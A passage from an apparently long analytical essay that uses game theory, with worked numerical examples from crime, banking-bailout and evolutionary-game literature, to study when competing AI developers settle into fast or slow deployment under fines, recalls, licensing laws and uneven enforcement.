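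Tabarrok uses the model to defend temporary crackdowns. When the governor of Indiana sent state troopers to Gary, critics objected that crime would return once the troopers left. But if the city also had a low-crime equilibrium, the troopers might move it there permanently, as the temporary fine did in the stag hunt. New York made little progress against subway graffiti when it cleaned a few cars at a time, because vandals soon painted them again. It had more lasting success when it cleaned nearly all the cars quickly. Tabarrok gives no figures for either city, so these examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

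In Tabarrok's model, people know the odds of punishment. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah 1991) instead has them estimate those odds from what they see around them. Someone who sees a lot of crime is likely to conclude that punishment is rare, and may then commit more. Groups in similar circumstances can therefore have different crime rates. For AI, this means that fast deployment could spread even if the agency had plenty of staff, so long as developers saw rivals release systems early without being punished and wrongly concluded that punishment was unlikely.

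A shortage of investigators probably matters less among the largest AI developers than among ordinary criminals. A riot can overwhelm a police force because thousands of people take part, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. In the example, a second team of investigators would raise p2 to 0.5 and remove the fast equilibrium. But few people can investigate an advanced AI system, and funding for a second team may be hard to defend. Once both developers are slow, neither team has a case to bring, and a finance ministry could easily conclude that the teams are unnecessary when they are in fact deterring fast deployment.

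### Systems too widely used to stop

Even an agency with enough staff may decide that punishment would do more harm than good. Suppose the government detects fast deployment six times in ten. A developer that is fast alone earns 13, so it can pay a fine of 10 and stay in business. Even if it closed, its customers could turn to the slow rival. The government therefore fines the developer whenever it detects the offence, and p1 is 0.6.

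If both developers are fast, each earns 8, which is less than the fine, so fining them could put both out of business and leave hospitals and banks without systems they rely on. The government fines them only if the systems turn out to be doing enough damage to justify that, which happens, say, one time in six. The chance of a fine, p2, is then 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. A developer loses 3 by going fast if its rival is slow, but gains 2 if its rival is fast.

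The closest theoretical model is in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012), which explains why so many banks took the same risks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks can invest more if they rely on short-term debt, but then they need fresh money if a crisis comes. Keeping reserves lets them survive a crisis unaided but reduces how much they can invest. The central bank can rescue banks in a crisis by cutting interest rates. Low rates affect the whole economy and encourage wasteful projects, and much of this harm is the same however many banks need help, so a rescue is worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble.

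A calculation with their formulas illustrates how this produces two equilibria. Suppose a crisis comes one time in five, each unit invested always pays 0.1 in cash, and lenders can claim 0.5 of what it earns beyond that. A bank with capital of 1 invests 1.67 and keeps 0.83 available for a crisis if it expects no rescue, but invests 2 and keeps nothing if it expects a full rescue.

Suppose also that the central bank values each unit of rescued investment at 0.1 more than the subsidy costs. When all banks have gambled, the rescue is worth 0.2 per unit of bank capital, and the central bank cuts rates if the harm from low rates is smaller than that. This is why Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." When all banks have kept reserves, there is nobody to rescue and no reason to cut rates. So whether banks expect a rate cut or not, they act in a way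 that makes the expectation come true.

A central bank steps in to help when many banks have taken risks, while a government facing many fast developers holds back from penalizing them. In both cases, a company is safer when many others make the same choice. Banks in the model do best in the equilibrium with the most generous rescue, at the public's expense. The two developers, however, would welcome a way out of the fast equilibrium, because each earns 7 after expected fines if both are fast and 10 if both are slow.

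Two further results carry over fairly well. Farhi and Tirole find that splitting up large banks would not help, because the central bank responds to the total amount of risk. Splitting a large AI developer into two fast ones would likewise leave the public just as dependent on fast systems. Farhi and Tirole also find that if some banks take risks by mistake, others become more willing to take them on purpose. In the example, a developer whose rival ignores fines earns 7 by going fast and 5 by staying slow, so one reckless company can be enough to make a careful one go fast.

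Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, study a simpler case in which two banks choose whether to lend to the same industry or to different ones. If one bank fails, the other can buy it at a good price. If both fail, nobody is left who could run them well, so the regulator may prefer to bail them out. The banks therefore have a reason to lend to the same industry and fail together. When one bank is larger, the small one copies it, though the large one would rather lend to a different industry. The large bank can buy the small one if it fails, but the small bank can seldom buy the large one, so it gains more if both fail together.

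Acharya and Yorulmazer cite the years before the debt crisis of 1982–84, when regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries. The pattern fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that bank managers also imitate each other to protect their reputations. If AI developers respond similarly, the smaller ones have more reason to match the leader's pace than the leader has to match theirs.

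Technology companies have already tested the idea that a popular product is hard to ban. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) describe businesses whose plans depend on changing the law. Some enter a market while their legality is doubtful and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. In some places, Uber cut its fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Such losses can make sense if every new customer will also complain when officials try to shut the service down.

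When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating in the state, Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. Within 48 hours of Uber also hiring lobbyists, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Several weeks later the state granted temporary permits to both Uber and its competitor Lyft. Lyft's permit matters most here because Uber's campaign also lowered the risk for its rival.

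These cases may not be typical, because Barry and Pollman describe these tactics mainly through the most effective companies. Other attempts failed. The internet television company Aereo went bankrupt, and the group ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on an unsuccessful campaign to legalise marijuana in Ohio. Uber's main tactic also relied on its own size, not on how many companies were doing the same thing.

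*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, also warns that the American government may lose some of its power to protect national security if any one AI provider becomes too big to fail. In the running example, such a developer would lower p1 as well as p2, because the government would hesitate to punish it even if it were the only one deploying fast. If p1 fell below 0.3, the slow equilibrium would disappear, and a change in what developers expected of each other could not bring it back.

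### A rule that falls on everyone

Some government actions cannot single out the fast developer. A licensing law, for instance, may impose the same paperwork and delay on a cautious company as on the one that provoked it. Suppose such a law lowers every developer's payoff by 5 and there are no fines.

If one fast developer is enough to bring the law about, a developer that goes fast alone earns 13 − 5 = 8, which is less than the 10 it earns when both stay slow. If its rival is already fast, the law will pass either way, so staying slow earns 5 − 5 = 0 and going fast earns 8 − 5 = 3. Both developers staying slow is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both going fast. The law still applies when both go fast, but going fast becomes attractive because staying slow no longer prevents the law. The law affects the developers' choices in the same way as a fine of 10 with p1 at 0.5 and p2 at zero.

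If the law comes only when both developers are fast, one goes fast and the other holds back to keep the law away. A developer earns 13 by going fast alone, compared with 10 if both hold back. If its rival is already fast, it earns 3 by going fast too and 5 by holding back. The developer that holds back therefore earns 5 while its rival earns 13.

That outcome depends on there being only two developers. Suppose there are ten, each gains 3 by going fast whatever the others do, and the government passes the law when at least four are fast. Three fast developers and seven slow ones form an equilibrium, since a fourth would gain 3 by going fast but lose 5 from the law. All ten going fast is also an equilibrium, because no single developer can stop the law by slowing down. This fast equilibrium disappears only if the government waits until all ten are fast.

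The interest-rate cut in Farhi and Tirole's model is a similar instrument, since the central bank cannot lower rates for one bank alone. They mention earlier models in which a government gives in once private risk-taking passes a fixed level, much like the four-developer trigger. In their own model, the central bank has no such trigger and instead weighs the costs and benefits of a rescue after the crisis has begun. This makes its response easier to explain but harder for banks to influence with a promise made in advance. A similar model of AI competition would have to specify what the government would gain from a licensing law and who would bear the cost.

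### When speed provokes a tougher response

More offending can also make punishment more likely. *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions* (Bar-Gill and Harel, 2001) finds that the crime rate's effect on the punishment an offender can expect can vary in both direction and size. One early AI release might attract little notice, while two in quick succession could alarm the public and persuade the legislature to give the agency more money.

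Suppose this makes p1 0.1 and p2 0.5. A developer then gains 2 by going fast if its rival is slow, and loses 2 if its rival is fast. Their speeds are strategic substitutes, and in equilibrium one developer goes fast and the other goes slow. The fast one earns 12 after the expected fine and the slow one earns 5, so each wants to establish itself as the fast one before the other does.

Tabarrok accepts that rising crime leads governments to spend more on preventing it, but says the public seems to react slowly. Strain on the agency and political backlash may therefore dominate at different times. In the first months of a rush, an agency has the same staff and more cases, so each developer's risk of enforcement falls. A few years later, the agency may have a larger budget and a stricter law. Developers who care mainly about the next release would respond to the strain on the agency, while those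 who plan further ahead would worry more about the backlash.

The prospect of a backlash can restrain companies before any law exists. Economists have studied this mostly in connection with pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model polluters that agree to cut emissions because the legislature may otherwise force them to. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model firms that clean up enough to discourage citizens from organising to demand a stricter law. AI developers might adopt safety tests or delay releases for the same reason. The slow equilibrium under a licensing threat looks similar from the outside, since developers behave cautiously and no law is passed.

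A shared threat has a weakness, however, because each developer bears only part of the cost that its own speed creates. Let the threatened law cost every developer *K*, and let it come with chance *a* if one developer is fast and *b* if both are. Going fast then gains a developer

- 3 − *Ka* if its rival is slow, and
- 3 − *K*(*b* − *a*) if its rival is fast.

For slow to be the only equilibrium, both gains must be negative, so *Ka* and *K*(*b* − *a*) must each exceed 3. Their sum, *Kb*, must then exceed 6, and since *b* is at most 1, the law must reduce each developer's payoff by more than 6, which is twice what the developer gains from speed. A reduction of 8 would be enough if the chance of the law were 0.45 after one developer went fast and 0.9 after both did, but a reduction of 5 would be too small whatever the probabilities.

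By the same reasoning, with ten developers the cost would have to exceed 30 each, three times what a developer earns when everyone is slow. A fine on fast developers alone would have to exceed 3, regardless of the number of developers, if the government caught every offence. The threat of an industry-wide law can therefore help keep developers slow when they already expect each other to be slow, but it is a poor way to end a race among many developers.

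### What a recall can do that a fine cannot

A fine takes money from the fast developer but doesn't help the slow one, which has still lost its customers. A recall may bring some of those customers back, because it takes the fast developer's product off the market.

For the systems that are too widely used to stop, p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1. Suppose that action against a lone fast developer still lowers that developer's payoff by 10, but now also restores the slow rival's market, so that the rival earns 10 instead of 5. A slow developer facing a fast rival can then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, compared with 8 − 1 = 7 if it also went fast. Staying slow was already better against a slow rival, and now it is better against a fast one too. The fast equilibrium therefore disappears, even though the government is no more willing than before to act against two fast developers at once.

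In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a surviving bank can buy a failed competitor cheaply, which gives banks a similar incentive to avoid failing together. The reward for a slow AI developer does not have to cover its whole loss. If p1 is 0.6, the developer needs to recover just over 3.3 of the 5 it lost. If it recovers all 5, p1 needs to be only a little above 0.4.

Real customers might not return so readily. A hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around one system may wait for the repaired version instead of moving to a competitor. A government may also be slower to order a recall than to impose a fine, because a recall interrupts the service even when the company can afford the penalty. Both problems grow with time, so a recall probably does the most good soon after a release.

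If the rival's market does not recover, there can be two equilibria even when p1 and p2 are equal. A recall that wipes out everything a fast developer has earned has the same kind of effect as the accident we added to the running example, because a developer with a fast rival has less to lose. Both equilibria exist whenever the chance of a recall is between 23 and 37.5 per cent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game with the same structure but no government. If both players develop safely, each can expect a payoff of 59. If only one develops safely, it gets 5.4, and the unsafe player can expect 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If both are unsafe, each can expect 68 if it avoids disaster. Both players developing safely is an equilibrium, and so is both developing unsafely, when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52 and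 92 per cent.

In the running example, the range with two equilibria vanishes if a recall also brings the slow developer's earnings back to 10 and two fast developers always face recall together. Both developers then go fast when the chance of a recall is below 23 per cent and slow when it is above. The two thresholds match exactly only because of the example's figures, but in general, the more a slow developer gains from a fast rival's punishment, the less reason it has to go fast itself.

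### Punishing one developer at a time

A government can also improve its position by changing whom it pursues first. Suppose the agency, which can handle one case at a time and wins half of them, announces that it will pursue A if both developers go fast. A then has a 0.5 chance of being fined for going fast, whatever B does. It would always lose 2 by going fast, so it stays slow. B can predict this, and knows that if it alone went fast, the agency would pursue it and it would also lose 2. B therefore stays slow too, which removes the fast equilibrium without a larger fine or more investigators.

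Punishing offenders one at a time could also help when systems are too widely used to stop. The government in that example was reluctant because it treated the two fast developers alike, and punishing both would have left customers with no alternative. If it punished only one, that developer's customers could move to the other. *Let the Worst One Fail* supports this idea with a result about banks. It shows that a government that cannot resist rescuing the banking system can still discourage recklessness if it supports the banks that performed best and closes or merges the worst.

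Suppose the government detects two fast developers six times in ten and fines only the less careful one. If they are equally careless, each has a 0.3 chance of being fined, which is exactly the level at which going fast stops being worthwhile. But a developer slightly more careful than its rival would avoid the fine altogether, so each has a reason to be a little more careful than the other, as long as the government can tell which is less careful.

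Both schemes treat companies differently for similar conduct, and a court might object. Singling out A by name would be especially hard to defend. An agency could instead publish a neutral rule for which developer to act against first, such as the one with the most users, but closing that developer would harm customers the most.

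## Finding every equilibrium and judging which is likely

So far, each developer has had only two speeds. Real developers can also speed up or slow down a little, so let pace be any number from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast). Write *x* for a developer's own pace, *y* for its rival's, and *p*(*y*) for the chance of a fine, which depends on the rival's pace. The part of the developer's payoff that it controls is

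(3 − 10*p*(*y*))*x* − *x*²/2.

The bracket is the market gain from speed minus the expected fine. The *x*²/2 term is an extra cost of speed. The first small increase in speed adds very little to this cost, and each further increase adds more. A developer gains by going slightly faster as long as *x* is less than 3 − 10*p*(*y*), so its best response is *x* = 3 − 10*p*(*y*), or 0 if that value is negative and 1 if it is above 1.

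### Drawing the best response

Suppose the chance of a fine falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 as the rival speeds up, the same two figures as for systems too widely used to stop. Then *p*(*y*) = 0.6 − 0.5*y*, and the best response is a steep line, 5*y* − 3. If the rival's pace barely affects enforcement, as when *p*(*y*) = 0.28 − 0.05*y*, the best response is a gentler line, 0.2 + 0.5*y*.

| Rival's pace | Best response, steep case | Best response, gentle case |
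|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | **0.4** |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | **1** | 0.7 |

The equilibria can be seen on a graph with the rival's pace on the horizontal axis and the best response on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line shows where the two are equal. Wherever the best response meets that line, each developer's best pace is the one its rival has already chosen, so the two are in equilibrium. The bold figures mark these points. The steep case has three equilibria, at 0, 0.75 and 1, and the gentle case has one, at 0.4.

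The equilibrium at 0.75 would not last. If a developer expects its rival to choose a pace of 0.74, its best response is 0.7, to which the rival's best response is 0.5, and the best response to 0.5 is 0. Starting at 0.76 leads to 0.8 and then 1. The middle equilibrium is therefore best read as a dividing line between the paces that lead to a slow industry and those that lead to a fast one. In the gentle case, every starting pace leads toward 0.4. Developers that begin at 0 move to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and those that begin at 1 move to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475.

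### How steep the response must be

Speeds are strategic complements in both cases, but only the steep case has several equilibria. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used the same diagram to explain how an economy can get stuck with too little activity. They prove that several symmetric equilibria are possible only if the best response has a slope of at least one somewhere, which here means that a developer matches or exceeds any change in its rival's pace. The slope is the fine multiplied by the rate at which the chance of a fine falls. It is 10 × 0.5 = 5 in the steep case and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in the gentle one.

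A best response can be steep and still produce only one equilibrium. If *p*(*y*) = 0.75 − 0.5*y*, the best response rises with a slope of 5 once the rival's pace passes 0.9, but it reaches only 0.5 when the rival is at full speed. The curve meets the 45-degree line only at 0, so slow is the only equilibrium. There are several equilibria whenever the curve crosses the line with a slope above one. If the curve lies along the line with a slope of exactly one, as with *p*(*y*) = 0.3 − 0.1*y*, every pace from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, because each developer wants to go as fast as the other.

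Even in a market with one equilibrium, a small change in enforcement can be amplified. Suppose that in the gentle case the chance of a fine drops by 0.01 at every pace, perhaps because the agency loses a lawyer. Each developer would speed up by 0.1 if its rival kept the same pace. But the rival speeds up too, which weakens enforcement a little more, and the equilibrium moves from 0.4 to 0.6, twice the direct change. Cooper and John give the general multiplier as 1/(1 − slope), which is 2 when the slope is 0.5. If the chance drops for only one developer, that developer speeds up by 0.133 and its rival by 0.067, again 0.2 in total. A government that estimates the effect of a budget cut from one developer's immediate reaction would therefore miss half the effect.

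Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show how an analyst can use the equilibria to bound the behavior of developers that have not yet reached one. In the gentle case, no sensible developer goes slower than 0.2 or faster than 0.7, whatever its rival does. A developer that knows this about its rival will stay between 0.3 and 0.55, and one that takes the reasoning a step further will stay between 0.35 and 0.475. With more steps, both limits approach 0.4. In any game of complements, the limits converge to the lowest and highest equilibria, and players who follow any of a wide range of learning rules also end up between them. Milgrom and Roberts apply this to an arms race in which each country's weapons make the other's more worthwhile. The race has only one symmetric equilibrium, so the countries will reach it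 from any starting point.

In the steep case the lowest and highest equilibria are 0 and 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result is of little help in such games, and an analyst needs another way to choose between the equilibria.

### Equilibria the diagram can miss

The 45-degree line shows only equilibria in which both developers go at the same pace. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) report in their survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*, that all equilibria are symmetric when the developers are identical and their speeds are strict complements. When speeds are substitutes, the line can miss other equilibria. For example, if enforcement gets tougher as the industry speeds up, with *p*(*y*) = 0.1 + 0.4*y*, the best response is 2 − 4*y*. This meets the line once, at 0.4, so an analyst who used only the line would predict two moderately cautious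 developers. But the best response to a developer at 1 is 0, and the best response to a developer at 0 is 1. Both of these unequal outcomes are therefore equilibria, and they are the stable ones. Plotting both developers' best responses on the same graph shows them.

Equilibria in which players choose at random are easy to overlook when there are only two speeds. If p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1, a developer loses 3 by going fast against a slow rival and gains 2 by going fast against a fast one. If its rival goes fast with a probability of 0.6, the expected gain from going fast is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the developer is indifferent between the two speeds. Both developers going fast with a probability of 0.6 is therefore a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos cite a proof that mixed equilibria of this kind are unstable under many forms of learning, so this one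 is also a dividing line between the equilibrium where both go slow and the one where both go fast.

Treating the mixed equilibrium as a forecast, when it is a dividing line, can get the effect of a policy backwards. If the fine rises from 10 to 12, the mixed equilibrium moves from 0.6 to 0.7, so each developer needs to be more confident that its rival will be fast before it goes fast itself. Read as a forecast, the same change would suggest that a higher fine makes developers faster.

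### Which equilibrium is safer to play

A developer that has no idea what its rival will do might treat fast and slow as equally likely. An equilibrium is *risk dominant* if its choices are the best responses to that belief, which is roughly the definition in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. The idea comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. With p1 at 0.6 and p2 at 0.1, the expected gain from going fast is half of −3 plus half of 2, or −0.5, so slow is risk dominant.

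For any p1 and p2 that give two equilibria, the average gain is 3 − 5 × (p1 + p2). This is negative when p1 + p2 is more than 0.6, so slow is risk dominant above 0.6 and fast is risk dominant below it. The table shows the results of this test for three of the government responses that produced two equilibria. One fast developer is enough to trigger the law that falls on everyone, which lowers each developer's payoff by 5.

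| Government response | Gain from going fast if rival is slow | Gain from going fast if rival is fast | Chance of a fast rival needed to go fast | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few investigators | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Slow |
| Systems too widely used to stop | −3 | 2 | 0.6 | Slow |
| Law that falls on everyone | −2 | 3 | 0.4 | Fast |

Under the law that falls on everyone, each developer earns 10 if both are slow and only 3 if both are fast. Fast is still risk dominant, because a slow developer with a fast rival earns nothing. Analysts who assume that companies will reach the outcome that is best for all of them would be wrong here and in the gentle case above. There, both developers would earn 10 at a pace of 0, but that isn't an equilibrium, because each would speed up to 0.2. At the actual equilibrium of 0.4, each earns about 8.1.

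### How private information can leave one equilibrium

The theory of *global games* helps justify the belief that the rival is equally likely to go either way, which may otherwise sound arbitrary. In a global game, the players are unsure of the payoffs, and each has its own slightly inaccurate information about them. The account here adapts an example from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) to two AI developers.

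Suppose the developers do not know exactly how much the market rewards speed. This reward, *g*, has been 3 until now. The fine is still 10, p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1, so a developer gains *g* − 6 by going fast if its rival is slow, and *g* − 1 if its rival is fast. If both knew *g*, they would always go slow when it was below 1 and always go fast when it was above 6. Between 1 and 6 there would be two equilibria.

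Now suppose each developer makes its own estimate of *g*, with a small random error, and had no reason beforehand to expect one value more than another.

1. A developer whose estimate is below 1 goes slow, because speed loses money even against a fast rival.
2. A developer whose estimate is just above 1 thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below 1 as above it. The rival is therefore slow with a chance of about one half or more, and going fast would lose about 2.5 on average. So this developer goes slow too.
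3. Its rival can work this out, so a developer with a slightly higher estimate also has to reckon with a slow rival, and the range of estimates that lead to a slow pace keeps growing.
4. The same argument runs downwards from 6. A developer with an estimate just below 6 expects its rival to be fast at least half the time, so it goes fast.

The table shows how far each round of reasoning gets if the gap between the two developers' estimates has a standard deviation of 1.

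| Round of reasoning | Slow if estimate is below | Fast if estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| In the end | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the only remaining equilibrium, each developer goes fast if its estimate is above 3.5 and slow if it is below. A developer with an estimate of exactly 3.5 thinks its rival is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the average of 3.5 − 6 and 3.5 − 1 is zero. Since the true value of *g* in the running example is 3, both developers will usually go slow. But with errors as large as those in the table, each would misjudge the market and go fast about 24 per cent of the time, so one would sometimes go fast alone.

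As the errors shrink, such mistakes become rarer, but the cutoff stays at 3.5. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) uses this reasoning to prove that in games with two players and two choices, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors approach zero. The reasoning can start only if developers think *g* might be below 1 or above 6, even if they consider it very unlikely.

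Morris and Shin extend the result to large numbers of identical players. Each should act as if every share of the others making a given choice, from none to all, were equally likely. Applied to a handful of developers, the same rule gives a less reassuring answer than in the two-developer example. Suppose the agency can pursue one case at a time and wins half of them, and going fast is still worth 3 in the market. If *k* developers are fast, each has a 0.5/*k* chance of a fine of 10, so going fast gains 3 − 5/*k*. Averaged over every possible number of fast rivals, this is −0.75 with two developers and about −0.06 with three, so they go slow. With four developers it is about 0.4, so they go fast. Both equilibria exist in each case, under the same agency and the same law, but the rule selects the fast one when there are more developers.

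Vives and Vravosinos note that in games with more players or choices, the equilibrium that survives may depend on the exact pattern of the errors. They add that many settings don't fit the framework, for example because people start from different beliefs. AI developers do seem to hold very different beliefs about the value of getting ahead.

### When public information brings back the other equilibrium

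The argument also fails if developers share too much accurate information. Suppose everyone reads the same public forecast that *g* will be high. A developer whose own estimate is low can still be fairly sure that its rival expects a high value, because the rival has read the forecast too. It therefore no longer has to treat its rival as equally likely to make either choice.

Morris and Shin calculate how much public information is too much. Let σ be the typical error of a private estimate and τ the typical error of the public forecast, both measured as a fraction of the range in which there would be two equilibria if everyone knew *g* (here the range from 1 to 6, which has a width of 5). There is only one equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

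σ²(σ² + τ²) / (τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)) ≤ 2π, or about 6.28.

Suppose private estimates are typically wrong by 0.5, so σ is 0.1. If the public forecast is typically wrong by 1, then τ is 0.2 and the left side is about 3.5, so only one equilibrium remains. If the public forecast becomes as accurate as the private estimates, the left side rises to about 67. With a public forecast of 3, there are then two stable equilibria again. In one, developers go fast on almost any estimate above 1, and in the other, they go slow on almost any estimate below 6.

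Public information has a large influence even when there is only one equilibrium. When developers have the less accurate forecast, each combines it with its own estimate and compares the result with a cutoff. The cutoff falls from about 4.7 to about 2.3 when the forecast rises from 3 to 4. The forecast changes both what a developer thinks of the market and what it expects its rival to do. Morris and Shin call this the publicity effect. At a forecast of 3.5, a small change in the forecast has about 15 times the influence that its information about *g* alone would justify.

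They mention some indirect evidence from advertising. An econometric study by Chwe found that makers of products people want partly because others have them, such as computers and beer, pay more per viewer to advertise to very large audiences, while makers of products such as batteries do not. It seems to matter to the first group that viewers know everyone else has seen the advertisement too.

AI developers have private information, such as internal test results, and public information that is closely followed, such as benchmark rankings and market forecasts. An analyst therefore can't assume that private information will determine which equilibrium occurs. If the public information is good enough, both equilibria remain possible.

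### Why a fast industry stays fast

When two equilibria remain, the industry's history may decide between them. To predict the effect of a policy change in a game of complements, Vives and Vravosinos start from the equilibrium that held before the change and follow the players' best responses from there. In the running example, preventing a fast industry and ending one are therefore different tasks. A slow industry stays slow as long as p1 is above 0.3. Once both developers are fast, p1 no longer affects either of them, because neither would be fast alone. The government has to raise p2 above 0.3 before either has a reason to slow down.

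Suppose again that p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1. A fine just above 5 keeps a slow industry slow, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. The fine has to exceed 30 to end a fast equilibrium, since 0.1 × 30 = 3. Once both developers have slowed down, the government can lower the fine to just above 5 without losing the slow equilibrium. A fine of 10 can therefore accompany either a fast industry or a slow one, depending on what the fine was before.

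A fine of 30 may not be practical when each fast developer earns only 8. The government would probably have to raise the chance of a fine instead, from 0.1 to more than 0.3, by acting against developers whose systems people depend on. If it had acted before either developer was fast, it would have needed only a believable threat against whichever developer sped up first.

These two thresholds also make it hard to learn from comparing countries. Suppose one country has a fine of 6 and a slow industry, and another has a fine of 25 and a fast one. Both equilibria exist at both fines, so the countries may differ only because they started in different places. The comparison doesn't show that fines fail or that they make developers faster. Milgrom and Roberts show that in a game of complements, a change that makes speed less attractive can never raise the slowest or the fastest equilibrium. An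 analyst should therefore compare slow equilibria with slow ones and fast with fast, then ask separately whether the policy could move an industry from one to the other.

### What happens when developers copy success

Companies may copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of working out best responses. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race of this kind with evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population.

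Two teams race through *W* rounds of development. In each round, a team is either safe or unsafe. A safe team pays a cost of 1 and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances at a higher speed *s*, which is 1.5 in most of the examples. The teams split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000. If inspectors discover unsafe work in a round, the team earns nothing from the market that round. A team that is always unsafe also has a probability *d* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. For a team that is unsafe half the time, the probability is half as large.

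A team can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the other team's previous move. In a population of 100 teams, each tends to copy others that have earned more, and very occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate what share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

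In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize. These are one team's approximate payoffs when *s* is 1.5, scaled so that each team gets 1 when both are safe.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 3(1 − *d*) | 1.5(1 − *d*) |

Han and colleagues divide the possible risks into three regions:

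- When *d* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 here, teams earn more if all are unsafe, and imitation leads them to be unsafe. This is the innovation zone.
- When *d* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from 0.33 to 0.78, teams would earn more if all were safe, but imitation still leads them to be unsafe. This is the dilemma zone.
- When *d* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), imitation leads them to be safe. This is the compliance zone.

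At the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, safety becomes risk dominant, which means it becomes the better choice for a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Imitation gives the same result. As a strategy spreads from one team to the whole population, the teams using it face every mixture of safe and unsafe opponents, and on average half of those opponents are safe.

The dilemma zone contains two different games. All safe is an equilibrium only when 3(1 − *d*) is less than 1, so *d* must be above 0.67. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt in which imitation selects the worse equilibrium when *d* is between 0.67 and 0.78. At a risk of 0.7, for instance, a team loses 0.1 by becoming unsafe against a safe rival but gains 0.45 against an unsafe one. In the stag hunt range, a temporary rule could make all the teams safe,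 and they might stay safe for some time, but random experiments would eventually bring unsafe development back. Even in the compliance zone, all unsafe is an equilibrium, so a population that starts all unsafe will not change immediately.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With five teams, its upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

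### Where regulation does harm

In the innovation zone, a rule that forces teams to be safe lowers what they earn. In a long race, inspections alone can have the same effect. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and the outcome depends on what teams earn in the market. With no inspections, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each before setbacks, the payoffs later used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If the setback risk is 0.2, imitation leads all the teams to be unsafe, and each earns 1.6 on average. If inspectors discover unsafe work half the time, being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and each team earns 1. Each would earn 1.2 if all were unsafe, even after the losses from inspections. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring of long races when the risk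 is low.

Their measure of welfare, however, is the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. That harm is the main reason governments consider regulating AI. If a setback hurt the public more than it hurt the developer, inspections would do harm over a narrower range of risks.

Another part of the result depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff formula. A conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe one copies it for almost the whole race but runs no risk of a setback itself. Under this assumption, with no inspections and a setback risk between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation favours conditionally safe teams over unsafe ones, although all would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues take this as a further case of too much caution. If the conditionally safe team ran the same risk as its rival, imitation would favour it only when the setback risk was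 above 0.5, which is also where safety becomes better for everyone.

In this model, inspectors discover each unsafe team with the same probability, however many there are. If enforcement weakened as more teams became unsafe, unsafe development would probably be harder to dislodge than these results suggest.

Later work by the same group looks for rules that do less damage when the regulator misjudges the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that punishing every unsafe team reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking in the innovation zone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies an alternative in which teams choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only those that sign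 and then break it are punished. This also reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but it leaves the innovation zone largely alone, presumably because teams facing little risk don't sign. The regulator then needs to know less about the race. This is a considerable advantage because data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually missing early in a technology's development, as *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) points out.

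## What developers can see of one another

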